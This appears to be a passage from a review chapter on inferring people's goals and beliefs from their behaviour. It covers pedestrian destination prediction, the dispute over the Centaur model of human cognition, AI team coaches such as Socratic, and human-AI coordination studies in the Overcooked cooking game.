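Their model infers desires and beliefs separately. The desire channel uses ten earlier trips to estimate how much the pedestrian likes each place. The belief channel compares those trips with five recent ones to estimate which places the pedestrian thinks are open. For example, someone who used to visit a café often and has stopped may believe it has closed. The final stage predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path, and has no other access to the earlier trips.

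The simulator supplied the pedestrians' true preferences, beliefs and destinations for 2,040 training trips. After training, the model received only the trips. The researchers compared it with five alternatives on patterns of false belief absent from the training data. The table gives the percentage of destinations that each method's first choice predicted correctly.

| Method | Half the path, familiar pedestrians | Whole path, familiar pedestrians | Half the path, new pedestrians | Whole path, new pedestrians |
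|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited place | 13.3 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Network, current path only | 25.8 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 43.8 |
| Network, current and earlier trips | 26.3 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 41.5 |
| The same, also trained on mental states | 28.5 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 44.9 |
| Model with separate channels | 34.4 | 51.9 | 38.0 | 55.9 |
| Bayesian planner | 34.0 | 94.4 | 39.8 | 94.2 |

The Bayesian planner predicts whole paths so well because its builders gave it the rule that pedestrians take nearly shortest paths. Among the networks, the one with separate channels is clearly the best, but another experiment suggests that its accuracy doesn't come from modelling what pedestrians believe. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief channel and retrained the model, its accuracy on the standard tests changed by less than one percentage point. A forecast score of this kind would therefore be much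 the same whether the model represented pedestrians' beliefs correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

The belief estimates are weak when scored directly. They are right for 76% of places, but predicting "open" every time would be right at least 79% of the time, because pedestrians never believe more than five of the 24 places to be closed. The F1 score for closed places is more informative. It combines the share of "closed" predictions that are correct with the share of closed places that the model finds. The model scores 33%, while predicting "open" every time would score zero.

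The edits gave similar results. Halfway through a trip, the researchers replaced the inferred desires with those typical of another category, as if someone on the way to class had wanted food instead. The predicted probability of that category rose by 0.15 on average when they took the typical desires from the model's own estimates, and by 0.34 when they put all the weight on the category's four places by hand.

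They edited a belief by marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed. Simulated pedestrians never set out for a place they believe is closed, so a faithful model would have reduced that destination's probability to zero. This model reduced it by 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. When each pedestrian's trips are treated as a single observation, the effect for familiar pedestrians is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.052), but the effect for new ones remains clear.

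The edits so far test only how the network responds to changes in its own variables. The researchers also gave the simulated pedestrian the edited belief or desire and let the simulator draw a new destination. That destination was the model's first choice in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the number of false beliefs, and among its top five in 33% to 47%. Picking places at random would give 4% and 21%. Even a perfect model would often miss, because the simulator chooses partly at random, but after belief edits the model predicted the exact destination little more often than chance.

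All this depended on training with the true mental states, which no one can supply for a real pedestrian. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that without such labels, researchers can't distinguish a model that infers beliefs from one that has learned something merely correlated with them. For real data, they suggest natural experiments. If a transit operator announces a disruption at a known time and some travellers change their routes only after the announcement, those travellers probably believed until then that the line was running.

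### When nobody knows the true model

An observer of real people can't calculate how far a model diverges from their true policy. It can still test the model in conditions unlike those the model was trained in, or have the model generate behaviour and look for effects that people are known to show. It can also change one cause of behaviour and compare the responses. Researchers have used all of these tests in a dispute about Centaur, a model that *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented in *Nature*.

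Centaur is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B that Binz and colleagues trained to predict what each participant chose in 160 psychology experiments. They transcribed the experiments into text to make a collection called Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They left the original network unchanged and trained only added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size.

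The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average NLL was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models from the psychology literature. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments in the comparison.

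Those models may have been at a disadvantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such models to one person and then predict that person's other choices, but in this comparison the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) adds that the comparison left out cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, which simulate memory, learning and other mental processes in detail.

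Binz and colleagues then tried experiments that differed from those in the training data.

| What was new | Centaur's NLL | Llama's NLL | Specialised model's NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three options instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur also did well in six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. These results are good evidence that it learned more than the details of particular experiments, but weaker evidence about how it makes its predictions. The carpet game has the same structure as the spaceship game, so a program that ignored the story and followed only the pattern of choices and rewards could have passed that test.

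According to Orr and colleagues, the preprint *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and the later *Nature* version tempered this claim. In the *Nature* version, Binz and colleagues say that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, and they leave a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

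### Letting the model choose for itself

Held-out likelihood scores one choice at a time, given what the person actually did up to then, which can make a poor model look good. For example, a person chooses 100 times between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. After 50 choices the machines swap payout rates, and a few choices later the person switches for good. Predicting that each choice will repeat the last one is right 98 times out of 99. A model based only on this rule, fitted to the record, repeats its last choice with probability 98/99 regardless of rewards. If it generates its own choices and is on the old machine when the rates swap, it has a 60% chance of staying there for the whole second half.

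An observer that plans several moves ahead has to run its model this way, because it can't yet see its partner's future choices and use them to correct its forecasts.

Binz and colleagues call such simulation a much stronger test, and report that Centaur passes it. In the horizon task, one of their examples, participants make four instructed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. People with six free choices are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, and an equivalence test showed that these averages were the same to within three points. Centaur's tendency to explore the less familiar machine was also similar to people's. In another task, some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded, and Centaur's simulated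 players showed the same mixture.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on three tasks and reached a different conclusion. In a game with swapped machines like the one above, Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did. When the two models played for themselves, Llama adapted to the swap more convincingly, and some runs of Centaur never adapted at all. The better forecaster was the worse simulator. (The comparison here was with a standard learning model, not with people, though people do switch within several trials of such a swap.)

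The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not been trained on. Players have to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones substantially more often than people do, and a model designed for the test beat it at both prediction and simulation.

The two teams disagree about how Centaur behaves on the horizon task. Namazova and colleagues found that having more choices left did not affect Centaur's choices as it affects people's, and that Centaur's share of good choices did not rise over the six free choices as people's does. Part of this is compatible with the result in *Nature*, since a player can match people's total without matching their pattern of choices. The findings about exploration are harder to reconcile. The *Nature* article summarises exploration by a parameter estimated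 from the choices, while Namazova and colleagues plotted the share of best choices directly. Running both analyses on the same simulated games would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic.

Later work gives some support to the result published in *Nature*. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which proposes automating psychological research, says that models like recent versions of Centaur generate data that are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. It doesn't answer the criticisms in detail, and it says researchers must keep checking such simulators against human data the models haven't seen.

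### Changing one cause of the behaviour

When an experiment is written out as text, its instructions affect what people do and are easy to change. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) added the instruction "Please choose option A" to multiple-choice questions of the kind Centaur had trained on. A cooperative person would choose A each time. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct before. It was apparently relying on other patterns in the text.

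Testing on the held-out participants could not have exposed this, because they had done the same experiments with the same instructions, and any shortcut that worked on the training data would also have worked on their data. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that the result shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the research programme. He noted that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best when the original text was intact. Ding said that the aim was not to deny Centaur's value. The *Nature* team had not replied to Live Science's questions when Live Science published the story.

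This result matters to anyone who wants to know how people would respond to a new instruction, which is a common reason for running a simulation. It matters less if Centaur is only used to predict ordinary experiments, because the instruction is artificial and unlike anything in Psych-101.

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object more broadly that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes simple changes. In their tests, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that Centaur recalled too many digits and gave reaction times that no human could achieve (*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the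 human mind. Others are skeptical*).

Binz and colleagues had also studied reaction times, with a more favourable result. They predicted these times from Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, since people tend to be slower when several responses are plausible. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in reaction times, compared with 75% when based on Llama's uncertainty and 77% when based on that of the specialised models. Centaur may therefore contain useful information about which choices people find hard, even though the reaction times it generates are unrealistic.

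### What success would show

Some critics think Centaur could pass all these tests and still reveal little about how people decide. Orr and colleagues argue that a theory of cognition has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember an event better the longer ago it happened, but the same network, trained on data from such people, would probably fit them just as well. They also ask what poor predictions from Centaur would have refuted, since the fault could have lain in the training data, the training method, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters.

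Binz and colleagues had the trained Centaur model predict moves in four economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players but only 35% of the time about artificial players with matching statistics. People in the original study also had more difficulty predicting the artificial players. This shows that the trained model is adapted to human behaviour, but it doesn't answer the objection, which concerns what the network could have learned from other data.

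Orr and colleagues also question whether Centaur and the participants did the same task. In one experiment, people saw coloured shapes and had to press a button for one colour but not the other. Centaur received a written transcript. To give a person the same task as Centaur, an experimenter would have to show them about 135,000 written records of other people's responses, then test them on the rest. Nobody has given participants the text versions, so there is no evidence on whether people would behave the same way with text, let alone use the same mental processes.

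Results from other language models most directly challenge the use of Centaur's scores to infer its internal mechanisms. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) studied the task in which some people plan ahead and others repeat what was rewarded. They gave several models a description of the task but did not train them on people's choices in it, and some predicted those choices about as well as Centaur did. Models without such training could also match human brain scans about as well as Centaur, though the *Nature* article had presented this kind of match as a sign that Centaur's internal workings had become more human-like. If models with different training can all produce a result, that result is weak evidence for any one account of what happens inside them.

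Da Pelo and colleagues call the inference from human-level behaviour to human-like mechanisms the "ascription fallacy", and they blame functionalism for encouraging it. The criticism is fair to anyone who thinks matching inputs and outputs is enough, but less so to functionalists who also care about the relations among internal states, which the tests of Centaur's behaviour hardly measure.

A model can be useful without meeting that standard. Namazova and colleagues compare a simulated participant to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. They object that Centaur doesn't yet simulate behaviour well enough to play the equivalent role. Orr and colleagues are much more hostile to the theoretical claims made for Centaur, but they praise the Psych-101 data and recommend improving Centaur as a predictor for practical uses where mistakes do little harm.

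Binz and colleagues also show how an opaque model can help researchers build an understandable one. In the experiment they used, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, generated a candidate rule in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. On a measure that penalises both bad fit and extra parameters, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts lowered the score to 71.7.

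The new model predicts as well as Centaur and can be stated in one sentence. Even so, participants may not weigh the two considerations against each other. Some might follow the count on some trials and the best expert on others. An experimenter could test this by changing one expert's reliability halfway through and checking whether participants' choices shift as the weighted average implies.

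## Using the model to build shared understanding in a team

A machine with a model of each team member can notice when two of them have incompatible plans and tell them before they waste time. The main reason to expect this to help is that human teams whose members have similar mental models tend to perform better.

### How strong the link is in human teams

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition. This term covers shared mental models and also transactive memory, which means knowing which teammate knows what. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis under the same title with nearly twice as many studies. They obtained these correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement:

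| | With how the team works together | With team performance |
|---|---|---|
| All team cognition | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Knowledge that members share | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Knowledge divided among members | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Shared mental models belong in the second row. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.39 means that a team in the top half for shared knowledge has a 63% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

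The link between shared knowledge and performance varies a lot between settings, and 80% of the true correlations should fall between 0.19 and 0.60. The 2010 analysis had also ranked the two kinds of knowledge in the opposite order, with correlations with performance of 0.44 for transactive memory and 0.32 for shared mental models. *Conditioning team cognition*, a later meta-analysis of 107 studies, again puts the overall correlation with performance at 0.35 and finds that it depends partly on who is in the team. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, which covers 23 studies, finds that it also depends on how researchers measure the models.

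The figure of 0.39 covers both agreement and accuracy, because Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues counted a study under shared knowledge if it measured how closely members' models matched either each other's or an expert's. We therefore can't tell from the figure whether agreement helps a team whose members are all wrong.

A correlation also doesn't show that similar models cause good performance. Teams that work well together have more chances to learn how their teammates think, and Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues cite evidence that teamwork and shared knowledge influence each other. Experience could also improve both. For example, flight crews who have flown together before tend to understand each other and communicate better. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that team cognition still explained an extra 7% of the variation in performance after they allowed for the team's cohesion and the way it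 worked. This makes some rival explanations less likely but can't rule them all out. Testing whether better agreement improves performance requires an experiment that changes how well a team agrees and measures the effect.

### Working out whether two movers disagree

*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI coach that tries to do this. One of its test tasks, Movers, is a harder version of the box-carrying task. Alice and Rob have to bring three boxes to a truck, and neither can lift a box alone. They can't talk, and each sees only the nearby part of the room, while the coach sees all of it. The team's score is 150 minus the number of steps it takes.

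Suppose Alice sets off towards box 1 and Rob towards box 2. The coach has an agent Markov model of each of them, in which the latent state is the place they plan to go next. With some invented numbers, it could proceed as follows:

1. **Infer each member's goal.** The forward pass gives a probability of 0.9 that Alice wants box 1 and 0.1 that she wants box 2. For Rob, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.
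2. **Compare the goals.** The probability that they want different boxes is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.
3. **Estimate the cost of the difference.** The coach uses its models to simulate the rest of the task. The team can expect to score 100 if both go to box 1, 98 if both go to box 2, and 90 if they go to different boxes, because one of them will stand waiting until somebody has a change of mind.
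4. **Decide whether to speak.** Getting both to box 1 would gain 10 points, which the coach weighs against the cost of an interruption.

Socratic's rule for the last step is to speak if

g(x\* | s) − g(x̂ | s) > c + δ

Here g is the expected score from visible state s, x̂ is the inferred pair of goals, and x\* is the best pair. For Movers, the researchers set the cost c to 1, for the step lost reading the message, and the safety margin δ to 5. The gain of 10 exceeds their sum of 6, so the coach pauses the game and suggests box 1.

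This rule uses one inferred goal for each member and ignores how certain the coach is about it. A more cautious coach would average over the possible goals. The team's expected score without a message would be 0.74 × 90 + 0.18 × 100 + 0.08 × 98 ≈ 92.4, and the gain from speaking would be 7.6, still enough to justify a message. If the coach were only 60% sure of each member's goal, the averaged gain would fall to 5.7 and the cautious coach would stay silent. A coach that used only its best guesses would still expect to gain 10 and would interrupt.

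Waiting for more evidence can also waste time. If Rob walks four more steps towards box 2 before the coach speaks, he may have to retrace them.

The third step is necessary because teammates sometimes should have different goals. In Flood, the researchers' other task, a police car and a fire engine have 30 steps to rescue seven people. Either vehicle alone can rescue the person at City Hall or the two at a campsite, but both must repair a bridge together to reach the four at the mall. A coach that interrupted whenever the vehicles' goals differed would disrupt a sensible division of labour.

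Calculating what an aligned team would score also takes more than forecasting what Rob will do. The coach has to predict how Rob would act if his goal were box 1, although he is now walking towards box 2, and this is a prediction about an intervention on his latent state. A model could predict his ordinary steps well and still get this wrong, just as a model that includes goals can fit the behaviour of bricklayer D, who has no goals.

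If the machine is one of the movers, it can avoid an interruption by changing its own plan. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) keeps a probability for each subtask the person might be doing. It chooses its actions using all these probabilities, both partners' positions and the list of finished subtasks. In its model, the person takes the best action for her subtask with probability q and otherwise acts at random, so the assistant can infer her subtask from her movements much as ROTE weighs its programs. In the paper's tasks, either partner can do any subtask, so the assistant can leave the person's current one to her and start another. Rob would instead join Alice at her box. Lin and colleagues tested the assistant only in numerical experiments.

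### What the coach achieved

Seo and colleagues fitted Socratic's models to data from 40 people, each of whom did both tasks with a robot partner. Participants marked their destinations as they played, as in the earlier box-carrying study, but could also correct the marks afterwards while watching a replay. The researchers fitted the models with BTIL, using 160 traces per task and 30% of the labels.

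The researchers then fixed one goal at a time in the fitted model and let it act for up to 20 steps. It completed the right subtask 79% of the time in Movers and 58% in Flood, and only 38% when the goal was the campsite. When it failed, it usually completed no subtask rather than the wrong one. These results show that the latent states roughly match their labels, but not that a person with the same goal would take the same steps.

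In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to play with or without the coach and analysed 30 from each group. Each participant had three scored trials per task.

| | Average score without the coach | Average score with the coach | Average number of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 78.6 | 90.8 | 3.9 |
| Flood (people rescued, out of 7) | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.3 |

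Both differences are statistically significant, and the scores already include a deduction for interruptions. In Movers, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 21.7 to 8.4, so the coach may have helped mostly by preventing very slow trials. Participants rated the coach 3.8 out of 5 in Movers and 3.3 in Flood. One complained that a suggestion came too late and wasted a few moves.

Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence that intervening helps than a correlation would be. It is less clear that intervening helped by improving agreement. The coach recommended the best plan it could find, using a view of the whole room that the players didn't have. A player could benefit from that information even if she and Rob already agreed. The control group had no coach, so we also can't tell from the experiment how much the learned models contributed. A useful comparison would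 be a coach that has the same view but follows a crude rule, such as speaking whenever the two players have walked apart for five steps.

Every team consisted of one person and a robot whose policy the researchers had trained, so only one member's decisions were hard to model. In a team of people, the coach would have to infer everyone's goals with models learned from human data. But the coach helped in Flood even though the model of human players was far from perfect, which suggests that such a coach can be useful despite a good deal of error in its model.

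### Agreeing on the goal but not on the facts

Alice and Rob could want the same box and still fail because they have different beliefs. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, studied this problem in a simulated search and rescue mission in Minecraft. Three players searched a collapsed office building for 15 minutes and could leave numbered markers for one another. Two of them received a legend in which marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "victim here". The third player's legend had these meanings swapped, and nobody told the players that their legends might differ. The other two might therefore waste time searching an empty room that the third player had marked with a 2, or skip a room that the third player had marked with a 1 because it contained a victim.

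The researchers used an observer, ToMCAT (not the 2025 network of that name), to try to infer who had the odd legend. Its latent variables represent each player's original legend, the meaning the team has adopted, and whether each player has just noticed a victim. It infers these from what appears on each player's screen and which markers they place.

Suppose players follow their own legend 80% of the time, and player 3 places three markers that all fit the odd legend. This has probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if player 3 has the odd legend and 0.2³ = 0.008 otherwise. If we start from a one-in-three chance and ignore the other players' markers, the probability that player 3 has the odd legend rises to 97%. ToMCAT's calculation is more complicated, because a player may drop an original legend once the team has agreed on a meaning.

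In cross-validation on 52 missions, ToMCAT identified the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On 12 other missions, it was right 41% of the time and human observers were right 33% of the time. That is about five missions compared with four, so these 12 missions provide almost no evidence that ToMCAT beats guessing or human judgement.

Many of its errors came from behaviour the model could not represent. Some players hardly used the markers, and one used marker 2 for rooms full of rubble, which the observer counted as evidence of the odd legend. The players talked throughout, but the model did not use what they said. It also relied on the fact that exactly one player had a different legend, whereas a real rescue team might have several misunderstandings or none. Soares and colleagues suggest that an assistant could step in when the observer is confident, but they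 didn't test whether this would help a team.

### Cooking partners with and without a model of the person

Experiments with the cooking game Overcooked provide more evidence about whether a machine needs a model of its partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version that later studies use. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps and deliver the soup for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and divided them into two sets. They used behavioural cloning to train a model of a human player on one set and a stand-in for a new person on the other.

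They first gave the model to a planner, which calculates its best actions given its partner's predicted actions. When the planner had the stand-in's exact policy, it did better than a planner that assumed an optimal partner. When it had the learned model instead, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. Loops can arise because the planner treats the predicted action as certain. If it predicts that its partner will step aside but she stays put, nothing has changed at the next step, so it makes the same plan again.

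They also trained an agent by trial and error with the learned model as its practice partner. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored significantly higher than agents that had practised only with copies of themselves or with a population of other programs. It did better in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. The same kind of imperfect model therefore helped an agent that only practised with it, even though it hurt a planner that treated its predictions as exact.

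Carroll and colleagues thought the agent had benefited from learning to expect human habits. Agents trained with copies of themselves, by contrast, used only one of two pots and stood waiting there while people filled the other. The researchers also mentioned another explanation, that the cloned player behaved erratically and so exposed the agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but allowed that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score without any human data.

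Later results support that possibility. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained an agent with artificial partners that had deliberately different conventions. In tests with 25 participants on one kitchen layout, it was the only agent that scored higher on average than an expert human partner did.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched for partners the agent handled badly. Their method, GOAT, measures regret, which is the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that scores 200 with its copy and 120 with the agent has a regret of 80, so the agent has something to learn from it. A partner that stands in a corner scores zero with anyone, so its regret is zero and the search does not select it.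 With 40 human participants, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method in a kitchen with two possible soups, but not significantly higher in a simpler kitchen.

The strongest result so far comes from varying both partners and kitchens in training. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. The new agent, CECP, scored highest, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five agents had trained in the kitchen they played in. Participants also rated CECP more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Its builders gave it neither a list of goals nor human data.

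But CECP does learn something about its partners. During training, it also predicts the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on the partner's actions, and it coordinated worse without this task. Zhang and colleagues could estimate a partner's skill from CECP's internal state. CECP also used this information. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, leaving the partner to add the last one. With a weaker partner, it tended to walk to a fuller pot and complete a soup itself. The researchers say its internal state captures a partner's broad skill but not their specific intentions.

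### What the kitchen results imply about faithfulness

These results are good evidence that a machine can be an excellent partner without a faithful model of the person, at least in a task like this one. Everyone in the kitchen wants to deliver soup, so the designers have already given the machine the person's goal, which is the hardest latent state to infer in other tasks.

When an agent isn't given the person's goal, training it with varied partners can fail. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where players can cook onions or tomatoes. A person who disliked onions picked up only tomatoes. The agent had trained with partners who differed in skill but not in preferences, and it still added onions, which made a mixed soup worth nothing.

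A machine that has to talk to its teammates also needs a variable that represents what they want. Socratic has one, but CECP's builders would have to find one in its network or add one before CECP could point out that two cooks were making different soups.

None of these studies compares team results for models that predict equally well but differ in faithfulness. The planner experiment comes closest, but its exact model also predicted more accurately. A simulation could easily make the comparison by having two robots fetch bricks for bricklayer B, one using B's model and the other using A's, which predicts pairs of bricks equally well. This would show that faithfulness can matter, but finding out how often it does would require an experiment with people.

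### People model the machine, and change as they do

A shared mental model also requires the person to understand the machine. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds a display to Overcooked that shows the AI cook's predicted next moves as a trail of arrows and icons. The person still has to infer the purpose of these moves. For example, if the arrows point right, right and up, she may guess that the AI is taking its onion to the top-left pot.

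People also learn about a partner by playing with it. Some of the agents Carroll and colleagues tested always left the pot by the same route, even if a person was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The researchers suspect this partly explains why their own agent's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, since people, unlike the simulated player, could make up for a rigid partner's faults.

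These adjustments can make a fitted model out of date even when the score barely changes. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) analysed 23 people who each played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the same fixed AI partner. The number of soups delivered stayed about the same, but people gradually took over more of the deliveries. A model fitted to the early rounds would therefore underestimate people's share of later deliveries. In 18 pairs of human players, by contrast, scores rose steadily as they worked out how to cooperate.

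An agent Markov model allows a person's goals to change in response to a teammate's actions, but it assumes that her policy stays fixed, which is false if her habits change over 20 rounds. Suppose she delivers a finished soup 20% of the time in the first ten rounds and 60% in the next ten. An observer that counts all rounds equally estimates 40%, which is wrong for both periods. Halving the weight of old data every two rounds brings the estimate to 59%, but makes it as noisy as one from only about six rounds of data. As another remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest continuing to collect games between people and the current version of the agent, and retraining the human model on them.

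A machine could also anticipate how its partner will adapt. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, tested this in a version of Overcooked where two cooks must settle on one of three recipes without talking. Their training has three levels:

- Level 0 partners follow a fixed recipe.
- Level 1 agents practise with level 0 partners, so they learn to adapt. They usually wait to see which recipe the partner has chosen.
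- The level 2 agent practises with level 1 agents. Since they tend to wait, it learns to choose a recipe early and let them follow.

The researchers trained six kinds of agent in the usual way, with fixed partners, and these agents completed a dish in 35% to 63% of episodes when paired with new partners that adapt. The same six kinds completed a dish in 68% to 92% of episodes if they had trained with adaptive partners. In a study with 25 people, the level 2 agent and its partner delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for another agent trained with fixed partners. The level 2 agent's success rate also tended to rise over the five episodes of a round, while the other agent's stayed flat.

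Leading in this way changes the behaviour the model is supposed to predict. If a robot commits to tomato salad and the person follows, her choice reveals little about which salad she wanted. An observer that ignores the robot's influence would count her choice as evidence that she likes tomatoes. The game avoids this problem because all three recipes are equally good. In a real kitchen, the robot would sometimes have to ask the person what she wants or wait for her to choose.

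## Deciding whether the model is good enough to act on

A kitchen robot whose model of its partner indicates that she is making tomato salad can fetch the tomatoes, ask her, or do a job that is useful whatever she is making. The best choice depends on how good the model is, and how good it needs to be depends on what happens if it is wrong.

### Which distinctions a decision needs

Most facts about a person make no difference to any particular decision. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, measured how detailed a model has to be for one decision. In their simulated classroom, a bully decides whether to pick on another pupil, and his choice depends on whom the teacher would punish. The teacher cares to different degrees about the bully, his victim and an onlooker. Dividing her concern among the three in steps of a tenth gives the bully 66 candidate models of her to start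 with.

The researchers first merged models that led the teacher to punish in the same way, which left four or five. They then merged models that the bully could treat as the same without doing any worse, which left two to four. For example, a bully who cares only about hurting his victim doesn't need to know whether the teacher would punish him. Finally, they let the bully accept small losses. Seven of the 66 types of bully needed only one model if they accepted a loss of up to 10%, so these bullies could stop modelling the teacher altogether. But one type still needed four when it accepted a loss of 25%.

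A reduced model of this kind is safe only for the decision it was built for. A pupil who wanted the teacher's help would need to distinguish between teachers whom the bully can treat as the same. Pynadath and Marsella also mention a case where behaviour isn't enough, because a teacher may prefer being liked to being feared even if her pupils obey her either way. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues similarly that a planner can swap one model of its environment for another if both lead to the same updates to the values it calculates, for every policy and value function it might use.

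Language models often predict correctly what a person will do while getting some of the beliefs involved wrong. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six models records of people moving objects around a house and asked where a particular person would go to fetch a particular object. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, answered correctly in 145 of 218 cases. When the researchers asked it separately what everyone believed, it made at least one mistake in all 145. Each answer depended on one belief, so the mistakes could be about other beliefs.

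A correct model doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In a second task, five people with partly outdated knowledge of one another's calendars each had to propose times for five meetings. In the cases Yin and colleagues could compare, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out what each of the 455 people believed but found the best plan for only 309 of them.

### Finishing a task with the wrong hypotheses

An observer can sometimes succeed even if all its hypotheses about its teammate are wrong. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies this for observers that have a list of types and choose the action with the best expected result.

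In one of their examples, two players each choose left or right, and they finish the task as soon as their choices match. The partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. The observer considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type predicts only about half of the partner's moves. But both correctly predict "right" for the second move, so the observer finishes by then whatever weights it gives them.

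Now suppose the observer's only hypothesis is that the partner repeats right, left. This hypothesis is wrong at every move, so the observer always makes the opposite choice. It never finishes, although it always expects to finish on the next move.

Albrecht and colleagues call hypotheses like this critical. They can trap the observer in a set of unfinished situations, even though some action would lead to completion both in fact and according to the hypotheses. The paper compares the observer with an ideal planner that always knows its teammates' types, and proves four guarantees:

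| What the observer can achieve | Condition that guarantees it |
|---|---|
| It may finish whenever the ideal planner may | The hypotheses are not critical, and the observer takes only actions that could really lead to completion |
| It is certain to finish whenever the ideal planner is | The hypotheses are not critical, and it enters only situations the ideal planner might enter |
| It is as likely to finish as the ideal planner | The hypotheses are not critical, and it takes only actions the ideal planner might take |
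| It is as likely to finish within any given number of steps | The observer's course of play and the ideal planner's are bisimilar |

The third guarantee is exact only if neither planner prefers finishing sooner. In the fourth, "bisimilar" means roughly what it meant for models of bricklayers, but it now applies to the whole interaction. The observer can be wrong about its teammates in any way that does not change the grouped situations or the probabilities of moving between them.

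Software can check for bisimilarity only if it is given the teammates' true types, which a designer has for simulated partners but an observer lacks for a stranger. Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a type that learns the partner's policy during play. If that type is guaranteed to learn the correct behaviour, the hypotheses eventually stop being critical. In the matching game, it would learn that the partner alternates.

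The observer can also test its hypotheses as it plays. The weights on the types can't show that all the types are wrong, so the paper's test generates many sequences of actions from a hypothesis and checks whether the partner's real actions would be unusual among them. With simulated partners whose action probabilities were random, the test's accuracy was usually close to 100%. It was much less reliable with partners that followed a decision tree, because a hypothesis could be wrong about a branch that the observer's own actions never reached. Making the observer act at random exposed more of these errors, but acting at random does little to help a teammate.

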